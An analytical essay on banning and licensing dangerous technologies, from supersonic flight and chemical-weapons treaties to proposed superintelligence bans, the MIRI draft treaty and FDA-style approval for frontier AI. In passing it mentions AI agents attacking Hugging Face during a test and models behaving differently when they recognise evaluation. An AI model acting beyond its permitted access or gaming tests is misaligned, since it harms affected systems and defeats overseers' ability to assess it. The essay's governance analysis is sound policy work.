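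The American ban on supersonic flight over land affected a technology that already worked. In 1964 the government flew military jets over Oklahoma City to test public tolerance, producing about eight sonic booms a day for six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents told interviewers they could not learn to live with the noise. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over land without special permission. The Anglo-French Concorde, which used a great deal of fuel per passenger, flew mainly across the Atlantic until 2003. High costs would probably have kept the market small even without the ban.

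The rule used speed as a proxy for noise, but a supersonic aircraft is not always loud on the ground. If it flies only slightly faster than sound at high altitude, its boom can bend upwards before reaching the ground, because sound travels faster in the warmer air below. In January 2025, Boom Supersonic broke the sound barrier with a test aircraft and reported that no boom was audible on the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the speed limit and write a noise standard to replace it. For half a century, the ban had discouraged work that could have shown it was no longer necessary, because manufacturers had little commercial reason to design a quiet supersonic airliner that could not legally fly at supersonic speed over land.

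In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror-image bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and all known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same versions. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite versions. It might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise invaders partly by shape, and the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, but the scientists, some of whom had worked towards a mirror cell themselves, thought a whole bacterium was at least a decade away. They would still allow work on individual mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs.

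Their call has no legal force. It is easy to follow at present because no company sells mirror bacteria and making them would take years of expensive work. But the exception for mirror molecules lets chemists keep improving the components, so the prohibited last step of making the bacteria may become easier. If small laboratories become able to do it, and not only a few large projects, a voluntary ban may no longer hold.

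### Bans across borders

A national ban does not stop a foreign laboratory, and governments have tried several ways of making bans hold internationally.

| Treaty, with the year it took effect | How members check on each other | What a cheat or a country that stays out risks | A known breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | They exchange information but have no inspectors | A complaint to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto | A vast secret Soviet programme |
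| Montreal Protocol, 1989 | They report production and trade, and scientists sample the air | Loss of trade in the controlled chemicals | Illegal production of CFC-11 in eastern China |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | They declare their sites, and an international body inspects them | Sanctions, and for outsiders a loss of trade in some chemicals | Syrian attacks with sarin and chlorine |

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the ban on biological weapons, then expanded its own programme, hiding part of it within a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but officials blamed infected meat. Western governments learned much of the truth only after senior scientists began to defect in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the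 programme in 1992. Soviet officials apparently believed that the United States had secretly kept its biological weapons. The United States had given them up in 1969, but without inspections it had no convincing way to prove this.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention watched members destroy the stockpiles they had declared. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Inspectors are much less effective against weapons that a government hides. Syria joined in 2013 and surrendered a declared stockpile, but investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine. Members can demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but none has ever done so.

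The Montreal Protocol restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer, and has eliminated nearly all production of them. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, so they had less to lose than the makers of a weapon or a unique product. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out costly, and a fund helped poorer countries change their factories. The treaty allowed some essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, for years. In 2018 scientists reported that atmospheric CFC-11 levels were falling more slowly than they should. Researchers used air measurements to detect the breach and trace much of the excess to eastern China, without having to enter a factory. Emissions dropped again after the government took action.

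Many of the replacement gases warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

### What a long list of restraint can prove

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that countries sometimes give up useful technologies, contrary to what many people assume, and surveys a long list of candidate cases. Some are delays, such as the flying shuttle, which weavers did without for about five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody thought of it. Others are decisions to stop, including most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, and Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

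Maas thinks such a survey probably undercounts restraint, because people remember the weapons states built and forget the ones they only planned. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when in some cases officials gave it up because of its risks or a treaty. The causes of restraint differ widely, though, and law was often a minor one.

| Case in the survey | What seems to have stopped or delayed it | What law contributed |
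|---|---|---|
| Mechanised sawmills in England | Investors wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them | Nothing except the rumour of a statute |
| American rainmaking over Vietnam | Press reports and political protest | A treaty signed in 1977, five years after the operation ended |
| American nuclear-powered cruise missile | Ballistic missiles did the job better, and testing was dangerous | Little |
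| Soviet national computer network | Infighting among officials | Nothing |
| Copper needles in orbit for military radio | Communications satellites made them unnecessary | Little |
| Most nuclear weapons programmes | Alliances, cost, foreign pressure and changes of government | A good deal in some countries, through the non-proliferation treaty |

The rainmaking case is weaker evidence for treaties than Maas suggests, because the treaty came after the programme had ended and could at most have kept it from returning. Japan's 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns is also a doubtful example. Historians have found that villagers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops, so the policy looks more like licensing than a ban. When one country gives up a technology, another may still develop it. The United States cancelled its nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, but Russia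 announced in October 2025 that it had flown one for 14,000 kilometres.

The choice of cases further limits the lesson. A list of abandoned technologies can show that restraint is possible, but estimating how likely it is also requires a count of the technologies that people pursued. If governments abandoned 100 promising technologies and built 100 others, they showed restraint half the time, but if they built 10,000 others, they did so only about 1% of the time. Including the forgotten cases that Maas mentions would raise the number of abandoned technologies, but many of those were probably poor ideas that needed no restraint.

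Bans on technologies that were feasible, profitable and hard to replace would be more useful to study. The four cases from science and aviation are of little help, because cloning has few customers, Concorde struggled commercially, genetic engineering had no products in 1974 and nobody can yet make mirror bacteria. CFCs were profitable, but their makers had substitutes.

Projects that governments abandoned on their own tended to have a long and uncertain route to success, no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge or a hostile public. In 2022 Maas judged these features weak or absent in AI, and did not claim that the record makes restraining it easy. The first three are still weak or absent, since many competing companies sell AI at every stage of its development. Public hostility has grown since 2022, and several members of Congress now propose bans.

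### From banned practices to a banned technology

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the list. Article 5 forbids systems that manipulate people into harmful decisions, exploit a person's age, disability or poverty, or rate people's behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Employers and schools may not use software to read emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use personality traits alone to predict who will commit a crime. They may identify faces in public in real time only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, and normally need advance permission.

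The lawyer complains that Article 5 lets companies build the systems it bans internally and applies only once harm is measurable. The complaint about measurable harm goes too far, because the ban on manipulative systems also covers those that are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The complaint about internal development identifies a real limit. Banning sale and use is enough for an emotion reader, because a firm gains little from one it may not sell or use. But a frontier model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

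The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would start much earlier. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 and Representative Greg Casar in the House the next day, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports. It combines a moratorium with a permanent ban on superintelligence, defined as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The permanent ban also covers any system with a "precursor" trait. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these traits include the ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

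The House bill's moratorium would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. It would last until the department was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. Until then, according to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Read literally, this could stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous fault. The conditions for ending the moratorium would also give the president unusual power. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

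Both bills were still in committee when The Standard and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described them. They will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass but noted that several employees of leading AI companies supported it. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

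Some proposed bans are narrower. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill with criminal penalties that would ban only self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. In November, Casar also argued for a "skinny bill" on AI that designs better AI.

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. Members would also restrict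 research that could improve training algorithms or make the agreement harder to verify.

| Part of the ban | Article 5 of the AI Act | Superintelligence bill | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Selling, supplying or using AI for listed practices | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying superintelligence or a system with a precursor trait | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research |
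| Main exceptions | Research before release, defence, some medical and police uses | Smaller systems with no precursor trait | Existing models and small training runs |
| Detection | National authorities and complaints | Monitoring and inspection by a new department | Chip tracking, inspections, spies and whistleblowers |
| Penalty | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to 20 years in prison, closure of companies, forfeiture | Sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the project |
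| Way out | Yearly review, but only legislators can change the list | None for the ban, while the pause ends once a department and its rules exist | When members judge the risks under control, perhaps after decades |

### Whether anyone can define what is banned

Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, and a system with any one of them would be illegal. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The bill's sponsors say in a press release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that AI models can already automate research and hack into computers. Since the bill also forbids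 possession, a company might have to disable such a model or remove the ability from it. Another listed characteristic, deceiving people, is at least as broad, because a chatbot that can write a detective story can also write a convincing lie.

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A person is reckless if they know about a serious risk and ignore it. An engineer can apply that standard to a known danger, but it is harder to apply to the risk that officials will decide a model's new skill "could lead to" something else.

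The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have already changed one definition. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which might describe some current models. In the bill they introduced three weeks later, a system must exceed people in most fields to meet the definition. This narrows the ban on superintelligence itself, but the list of precursors still extends the ban to much weaker systems.

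The lawyer on LessWrong would keep the idea of precursors but define them precisely. A ban on whatever might cause human extinction can't work, since nobody could prove a violation until it was too late. Nuclear agreements instead use measurable thresholds, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile's ability to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These thresholds are less like bans than the post implies. The plutonium figure is the amount whose loss international inspectors aim to detect, and the missile threshold comes from an informal arrangement among exporting countries. Still, they show that officials can agree on a number to represent a danger.

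For AI, legislators could replace "greatly accelerate" with a named test and a score, such as the share of a laboratory's research tasks that a system completes without help. This would give engineers fair notice, but the rule would have the same weaknesses as other triggers based on tests. Legislators could instead leave the definition open but limit the power to single emergencies. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the proposed Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend one company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would then need evidence about that company, and nobody would go to prison for misjudging beforehand what the phrase meant.

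### Secret and foreign development

A domestic ban may let another country take the lead. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. Scher and colleagues, who support a halt, estimate that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between only the United States and China might last a couple of years before a third party caught up. Casar's bill would tell the government to seek an international ban, but the American pause would not depend on one.

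Scher and colleagues reply that large-scale training depends on thousands of specialised chips, which governments can track because so few companies make them. Under the draft, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and nearly five years to reach 10^24. Someone evading the limit could link 60 such groups over the internet and reach 10^24 in about a month, ignoring the time lost in communication. They would need to hide about $30 million of chips, so inspectors would have to look for patterns of purchases and electricity use as well as large buildings.

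This part of the agreement is easier to verify than the ban on biological weapons because it covers chips, which, unlike germs, cannot be multiplied in an ordinary laboratory. The research restrictions are essential because, with efficiency improving sixfold a year, in about 31 months a training run of 10^24 operations could achieve what now takes 10^26. But they are hard to verify, much like the biological weapons ban, because a researcher can develop a better algorithm on a small computer without releasing any gas that inspectors could detect. The draft therefore relies on interviews and whistleblowers. Defectors did expose the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after it had run for well over a decade.

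Some countries might refuse to join. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent for offering them incentives as well as threats, and the draft would give members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. But while a CFC producer could keep its customers by switching to another gas, a government that believes superintelligence would decide a war has no comparable substitute, and would have to be convinced that its rivals had stopped too. The draft therefore allows the United States and China to use their own intelligence services to check compliance, rather than rely on a central inspectorate. Each would have to let the other see more of its industry, and Scher and colleagues accept that secrets might leak.

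### What a ban would give up

The most certain drawback of a ban is losing the good that the forbidden systems would have done. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would sacrifice useful capabilities, burden industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. They also say that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. They make an exception for superintelligence because they think it could cause human extinction, and they consider even a 10% chance of that unacceptable. A reader who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that officials would learn little during the ban, has much less reason to accept these drawbacks.

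Both proposals try to preserve some of AI's benefits. Roll Call reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". The draft agreement lets hospitals and laboratories keep using their existing models, including those more capable than any new model it would allow developers to train.

A limit based on computation can still stop useful scientific models with no general abilities. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10^21 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, so it would not have needed approval under the draft. But the draft would have banned the training of ESM3, a 2024 model that designs new proteins, because it took slightly more than 10^24 operations. Negotiators could exempt models trained only on scientific data, but designing proteins is also one of the skills that might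 help someone make a biological weapon. Inspectors would then have to examine the purpose of each exempt project, which a simple numerical ban was supposed to make unnecessary.

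## Licensing and prior approval

Licensing bans an activity but lets officials grant exceptions case by case. In the United States, for example, nobody may sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it.

### The steps of an approval

Most approval systems follow the same order. A statute forbids an activity without permission, and a company applies for permission and submits evidence, usually from tests it has paid for. Officials review the evidence, then approve the application, refuse it or ask for more evidence. They attach conditions to an approval, such as a maximum dose, and monitor the product once people are using it. If the product proves dangerous, they can withdraw the permission, and a company that disagrees can appeal.

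American drug law acquired these steps through a series of failures. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people (Salvador 2024, *Certified Safe*). The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within a limited time, initially 60 days, the company could start selling.

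The 1938 law also left a gap before drugs went on sale. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, explains that companies could give doctors experimental drugs with almost no government control. In the early 1960s an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. But 1,200 American doctors had already received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and given them to about 20,000 patients, of whom 624 were reportedly pregnant. Ten deformed babies were born to American women who had taken these tablets early in pregnancy.

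In 1962 Congress extended the system by requiring companies to submit a plan before testing a drug on people and to prove that the drug worked as well as that it was safe. Silence from the FDA no longer counted as approval. The paperwork grew too. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for one product in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

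The FDA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) all use prior approval, but they place their checks at different points.

| Step | New drug (FDA) | New airliner (FAA) | Nuclear reactor (NRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early check | The company submits a trial plan and may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects | The company and the FAA agree which safety requirements the design must meet | The NRC reviews the site and preliminary design before it permits construction |
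| Evidence | Laboratory and animal studies, then three phases of human trials | Calculations, ground tests and test flights | Accident analyses, component tests and inspections during construction |
| Permission | Approval for stated uses | A type certificate for the design and a production certificate for making copies | An operating licence |
| Monitoring | Reports of side effects and follow-up studies | Reports of defects and compulsory repairs | Inspectors stationed at each plant |
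| Withdrawal | Usually after a hearing | The FAA can ground a whole fleet at once | The NRC can order a shutdown |
| Appeal | A federal appeals court | A safety board for revoked certificates, then the courts | A licensing board, the commissioners, then the courts |

Drug trials test a drug on progressively larger groups of people. The first phase typically involves 20 to 100 people and tests mainly for harmful effects, the second involves up to several hundred patients, and the third involves 300 to 3,000. A company can stop after any phase, so a bad drug injures fewer people and wastes less money than it would if the only test came at the end.

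Aircraft certification requires a manufacturer to prove that its design is safe and, separately, to show that it can build every copy to that design. The FAA lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best. Salvador considers the process remarkably successful and notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That figure leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived officials about a new flight-control system.

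Nuclear law traditionally required one permission to build a reactor and another to run it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers this a useful model for preventing accidents with AI. The two-step process can also leave a company with an expensive plant it cannot use. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island cost about $6 billion, but local governments refused to take part in an evacuation plan. By the time the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) granted a full operating licence in 1989, the owner had agreed to close the plant, and it never went into commercial operation. That year the NRC introduced a combined licence that settles most questions before construction.

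Politicians often respond to slow reviews by setting a deadline. A May 2025 executive order limits the review of new reactors to 18 months, according to *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026). A regulator can meet such a deadline by hiring staff or accepting less evidence. The FDA's median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and its median review of standard applications took 10.1 months in 2018, according to Guha, Lawrence and colleagues in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They cite research suggesting that weaker evidence may account for some of the time saved.

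Withdrawing an approval is often harder than refusing one, because by then the company has sales to defend. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on limited evidence. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. The FAA had an easier case in January 2024 because the failure was a visible accident. A panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX in flight, and within a day the agency grounded most planes of that model.

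### What officials can measure

The FDA can compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who do not. The company must name the disease the drug is meant to treat, so officials know which patients to study and what would count as success. The drug also stays the same after approval.

The FAA can rely on physics when it approves an airliner's design. The wings must carry one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 on the ground until they broke, at 154% of the expected maximum. Engineers know how metal behaves under stress, so they can learn a great deal about thousands of later flights from a few such tests.

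Nuclear regulators have a harder problem because they can't measure how often reactors melt down by testing them. Engineers instead list the combinations of failures that could damage the core and calculate their likelihood from experience with pumps, valves and power supplies, though they can miss kinds of failure they didn't think of. The NRC uses a benchmark of about one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, the 94 reactors running in the United States would have one about every 106 years.

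An AI regulator would lack much of what regulators of drugs and aircraft rely on. A drug can be judged against the disease it treats, but a general-purpose model has no single use, and its developer may change it every few weeks. Engineers can read every number inside a model but cannot reliably calculate from them how it will behave. They can consult records of how often a pump fails, but they have no such record for models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Unlike a wing, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. An AI regulator would have one advantage, which is that copies of a model are identical, so it would not need to inspect each one the way each aircraft is inspected as it leaves the factory. It would focus instead on where the copies run and who can steal them.

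### Weighing two kinds of mistake

Any review lets some dangerous products through and stops some safe ones. Suppose companies submit 100 products for approval, 5 of which are dangerous, and the review catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones. On average, it blocks 4 dangerous products and 9.5 safe ones, and lets 1 dangerous product through. About 70% of the refusals are mistakes, even though the review is fairly accurate.

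Let *D* be the loss from one dangerous release and *B* the loss from one wrongful block. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, the system prevents more loss than it causes if 4*D* > 9.5*B*, or if *D* is more than about 2.4 times *B*. Different assumptions change this threshold a good deal.

| Assumption | Dangerous products blocked | Safe products blocked | Review pays if *D* is more than |
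|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 9.5 | 2.4*B* |
| Only 1 product in 100 is dangerous | 0.8 | 9.9 | 12.4*B* |
| A stricter review catches 95% but stops 30% of safe products | 4.75 | 28.5 | 6*B* |
| Officials cannot tell the products apart and stop 10% of each kind | 0.5 | 9.5 | 19*B* |

If *D* is above 6*B*, the stricter review is better than no review. But it stops only 0.75 more dangerous products than the original review, along with 19 more safe ones, so the extra strictness is worthwhile only if *D* is more than about 25 times *B*. The last row matters most for AI. If *D* is above 19*B*, banning all 100 products would also be worthwhile, because 5*D* would exceed 95*B*. Licensing is better than both a ban and a free market only when officials can tell dangerous products from safe ones better than chance.

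Reviews also take money and time. If the burden of each review is a tenth of the loss from a wrongful block, 100 reviews add 10*B* to the total and raise the break-even point in the original example from 2.4*B* to about 4.9*B*. However, some companies will make their products safer, or give up on bad ones, because they expect a review. The table leaves out that benefit, which may be larger than the number of refusals suggests.

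### How much the 1962 drug law cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the losses from stricter drug approval. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs based on a single formula that no company had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how many new drugs would have been introduced without the new law. In simplified form, the model is *n*ₜ = *k*(*N*\*ₜ − *N*ₜ₋₁), where *n*ₜ is the number of new drugs in a year, *N*\*ₜ is the number of formulas companies would like to have available, and *N*ₜ₋₁ is the number they already have. The number they want depends on recent sales of prescriptions and doctors' services, and *k* is the share of the gap they close each year, about two-thirds.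 The model predicted an average of 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but the actual average was 25 lower.

Patients lose nothing if the missing drugs would have been useless, so Peltzman compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later. If advertising had misled doctors, demand should have dropped as they learned the truth. It hardly did, and Peltzman concluded that patients had wasted little on ineffective drugs before 1962. According to Seidman's summary of Peltzman's estimates, the law saved patients about $100 million a year in wasted spending, but cost them $300 million to $400 million through fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. Peltzman put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

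The test of waste depends on doctors finding out which drugs work. Seidman points out that a doctor who cannot run a large controlled experiment generally learns little from experience. Many patients would recover without treatment, and a doctor may credit the drug they were taking. Steady demand for a drug is therefore weak evidence that it works.

The drop in new drugs is better established, though its size is uncertain. Introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model explains almost all of that earlier fall by changes in the market, but it rests on only 15 observations. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. This rough check implies that the American flow fell by 54% relative to Britain's, while the model implies a fall of 66% over the same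 later years. Peltzman thought the British comparison understated the effect, because British firms also sold in the United States and American law led them to drop some drugs.

Peltzman's 1973 article leaves out the effects on safety, which he treated in a separate study. That study weighed occasional disasters like thalidomide against delays to major new treatments, and Seidman calls it highly speculative because nobody knows how many of either to expect. The 1973 article is good evidence that requiring proof of effectiveness reduced the number of new drugs, but much weaker evidence that it left patients worse off overall.

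Peltzman did not count the harm that slow approval can do to the wider economy. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, finds that faster approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits because the vaccines helped the economy as well as people's health. Mulligan also observes that people waiting for an approved treatment often turn to unapproved ones that may be unsafe. A regulator that compares a new drug with no treatment will therefore underestimate the harm of delay.

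### How strict a test should be

A drug trial can pass an ineffective drug or fail an effective one, and officials have to balance the two risks. By convention, they set the threshold so that a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing. The FDA has traditionally asked for two such trials, which would reduce the chance of passing both to about one in 1,600.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked whether one threshold makes sense for every disease. They took 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States and calculated the threshold for each that would minimise expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times as lenient as the standard threshold. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the standard.

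*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version, shows how the method works. It measures the severity of a disease as (*D* + *Y*)/(*D* + *N*), where *D* is the number of deaths in a year, *Y* is the number of years people lived with disability, weighted by how bad it was, and *N* is the number of people with the disease. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05 and the side effects of medical treatment 0.07. Rejecting a drug that works for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as harmful per patient as approving one that has side effects and no benefit, but for prostate cancer, approving the ineffective drug is more harmful.

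The results depend on some generous assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that every drug entering a trial had a 50% chance of working. With a 20% chance, their formula would give a threshold of about 7% for pancreatic cancer instead of 28%. They also applied the same estimate of side effects to every drug and did not consider that companies might submit weaker drugs if the test became easier to pass. The ranking of diseases is more reliable than the exact percentages.

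The FDA has moved only part of the way towards such methods. In January 2026 it published guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. The first design the guidance proposes still calibrates the trial to the rate at which ineffective drugs pass (*FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, blog post, 2026).

The same reasoning would make an AI licence stricter for a model that adds danger and little benefit than for one that might cure a disease. But a patient with pancreatic cancer accepts the risk of a bad drug in the hope of living longer. If a model helps someone release a virus, most of the victims will not have agreed to the risk, so a regulator cannot simply weigh their losses against the users' gains as if both fell on the same people.

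### Early plans for an AI licence

Licensing was a popular idea in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate that the company supported licensing requirements like those common in high-risk industries. In May 2025 he told senators that a heavy system of prior approval would be "disastrous".

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out one of the earliest detailed cases for licensing frontier AI. It considers one licence for releasing a frontier model widely and another for developing one. The development licence would address the risks of internal use and of theft before release. It could require security for the weights, a record of safety incidents and a risk assessment before training. American law already controls some dangerous research in this way. Laboratories that hold certain pathogens must register, and experimental aircraft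 need a special certificate before they can fly.

Anderljung and colleagues did not recommend licensing for the models of 2023, which they thought might not be dangerous enough to justify the burden. They warned that early rules could become rigid, slow safety research and strengthen the largest companies. They wanted governments to invest first in standards, tests and expert staff.

Salvador turned the idea into a full procedure modelled on aircraft certification and run by a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. Developers would report how much computation they planned to use, and only projects above 10^26 operations would go through the rest of the procedure. Before training, the developers of those projects would have to apply for authorisation, describe the model and its security, and forecast its capabilities at several points during training. If the model turned out to be much more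 capable than forecast, officials would learn that its developer did not fully understand what it was building.

During training, the developer and the agency would agree on a certification basis, a list of everything the developer must demonstrate. After training, the developer would run the agreed experiments and the agency would verify the results. A model that passed would receive a deployment card stating who could use it and with which safeguards, and the agency could order a recall if new dangers appeared.

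Salvador's scheme would close the gap that thalidomide exposed, because officials would be involved before the model existed. Its threshold was less successful as a way to choose which models to examine, since most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it. Salvador also admits that nobody yet knows how to write a complete certification basis or design reliable experiments for each item on it. The aircraft procedure works because engineers had decades of accidents to draw on when writing the list.

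### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that has some features of a licensing scheme but includes no decision to approve or refuse a model. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released such a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

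The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had performed very badly in every test. The department would write a report on the dangers it found, and within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Senator Adam Schiff's later MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before release.

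This sequence has considerable merit because officials would see how models fail before they had to decide what counts as failure. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so it would not stop a developer from using an untested model internally. No test could meet some of the bill's other aims. For example, the department would have to estimate the likelihood of incidents including a "significant erosion" of healthy labour markets, which depends on what thousands of employers do with many different models.

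Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* suggests the fine would probably deter companies from treating it as a cost of doing business, but the minimum looks too low for that. A model that earned $10 billion a year would bring in about $27 million a day, so a court would have to impose far more than $1 million to make a breach unprofitable. The article also quotes Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, who says testing before release is important "but it is not enough" and wants companies to report incidents afterwards. The FDA and the FAA both depend on such reports.

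Congress had not passed the bill by February 2026, and like the superintelligence bills it will lapse in January 2027.

### The case that licensing would fail

Ho also co-wrote the most thorough critique of AI licensing with Guha and other colleagues. They examined whether an agency could carry out the proposals and found problems at nearly every step.

The difficulties of licensing advanced AI begin with a lack of tests. Car makers design crash tests to imitate common accidents, but officials would have to set criteria for a model that has no particular task. They would also have to decide when an update changes a model so much that it needs a new licence. The FDA faces this second problem with medical devices that contain AI, of which it had approved 950 by August 2024. It has begun to let manufacturers describe certain updates in advance so that one approval covers them all, which is easier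 for a program that reads X-rays than for a chatbot.

Guha and colleagues doubt that a government licensing agency could hire enough experts to write criteria, review license applications and catch offenders. Better algorithms would increase the number of applications and make it easier to avoid the agency. Foreign developers could ignore it. The agency might also duplicate the work of existing regulators, who know more about medicine or banking.

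Guha and colleagues also fear that licensing would protect large companies from competition. They cite a study of 63 new medicines that estimated the median cost of bringing one to market at $1.141 billion. In some American professions, licensing combined with discrimination by unions and schools to drive out Black workers. Licensed companies and professionals also have reason to lobby for rules that keep others out. Guha and colleagues also report evidence in favor of licensing, including studies in which it improved the quality of health care.

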